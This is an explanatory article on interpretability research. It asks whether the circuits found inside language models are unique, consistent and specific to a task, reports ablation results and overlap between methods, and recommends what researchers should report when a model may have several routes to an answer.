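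The proof leaves out the normalisation steps between layers and assumes that connections have approximately linear effects on the task. Ablating half a model can easily violate linearity, and the routes on the Dallas prompt may also interact. The counting argument only shows that two circuits agree with each other, and both could be wrong. The proof separately assumes that both are faithful, meaning that they stay close to the full model. The theorem makes it plausible that a faithful circuit has alternatives, but the experiments are better evidence for this.

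### Consistency and specificity

A circuit for capitals should also be similar from one capital to the next, and different from a circuit for addition. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested both properties on six tasks, including addition, the name task and school science questions. It used five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers selected the 10% of components with the highest estimated effect. The task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of the examples.

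Consistency is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, the researchers compared two kinds of damage:

specificity gap = accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by removing another task's circuit.

The results depended almost entirely on the size of the units:

| Units in the circuit | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap (average) |
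|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP layers | 89% | 0.7 points |
| Single neurons | 4% | 29.4 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers were stable, but removing the circuit for a different task did almost as much damage as removing the circuit for the task being tested. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. Finding MLP layers in a circuit for factual recall is therefore weak evidence that they store the facts, because the model may need the same layers for arithmetic.

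The low consistency of neuron circuits is easier to accept for factual recall than for addition. If different neurons help to recall different facts, a circuit for France should differ from one for Japan even if the model uses the same route for both. But then a list of neurons for one prompt can't explain how the model recalls capitals in general. Interpretable features didn't solve the problem in a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, where they behaved much like neurons.

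The circuit found also depends on the method used to estimate each component's effect. A second method gave the same contrast between large and small units as the method used in the table, but the circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by only 23%. Circuits that the table's method found for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. A difference between two published circuits may therefore reflect the researchers' methods more than the models or tasks.

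### What a partial circuit is good for

Circuits are still useful even when several reproduce the same behaviour. Removing a circuit often does more damage than removing random components of the same kind. Chen and colleagues say that the circuits in their study are meaningful and causally relevant, but they object to calling any one of them *the* mechanism.

An incomplete circuit can also lead to correct predictions about a model's behaviour. The circuit from Wang and colleagues relies on detecting which name appears twice, so a second mention of Mary should confuse the model. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one. GPT-2 then preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length didn't cause the errors. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of this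 test without knowing the circuit.

Circuits can also share a mechanism even when their lists of connections differ. In the copying task, the strict core contained a high proportion of heads known to work together in copying. Some attend to the previous word, and others use that information to find an earlier match and copy what came next. In the largest Pythia model, all 25 heads that attended to the word to be copied were in the core. The explanation that the model finds an earlier match and copies the next word is better supported than any of the 75 circuits taken as a complete wiring diagram.

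Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may not need to be unique if its purpose is to predict or control behaviour. For the Dallas question, a circuit through Texas is enough to predict that a strong signal for California will produce "Sacramento", whether or not there is also a shortcut. It isn't enough to predict what the model will answer without the Texas signal. A partial circuit can support the claim that the model uses Texas, but the claim that the model gets Austin by way of Texas also requires evidence about what the circuit leaves out.

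### What to report when there may be several routes

A claim about two routes should report how far the right answer leads in the full model, with each route alone, with each route removed, and with both removed. When one route is removed, the rest of the model must stay on, because otherwise the test is the same as running the other route alone. The difference between those two results shows how much depends on components outside both circuits. The results should be reported for individual prompts, because an average can't distinguish routes that work together from routes that handle different prompts.

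Researchers also need to state which units they used, what replaced the removed values, and whether they kept only the selected connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three independent searches, keeping the connections that appear in most of them, and testing every circuit on the prompts used to find the others. Repeating the search with a second method would show how much of the circuit depends on the first method. To test specificity, researchers could remove a circuit for another task, such as naming currencies, and check that this harms performance on questions about capitals less than removing the capitals circuit does.

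Two circuits with little overlap should count as two mechanisms only if there is evidence that they compute the answer differently. Disrupting either of two separate groups of neurons can break an answer even when both groups belong to the same route. In the networks that copied or recalled, the evidence came from ablations that damaged one ability and spared the other. To distinguish composition (Dallas to Texas to Austin) from a shortcut (Dallas directly to Austin), one could replace Texas while leaving the direct input from Dallas unchanged, and then do the reverse. If "Austin" keeps a clear lead after both circuits are removed, the explanation is still missing at least one source of support for it.
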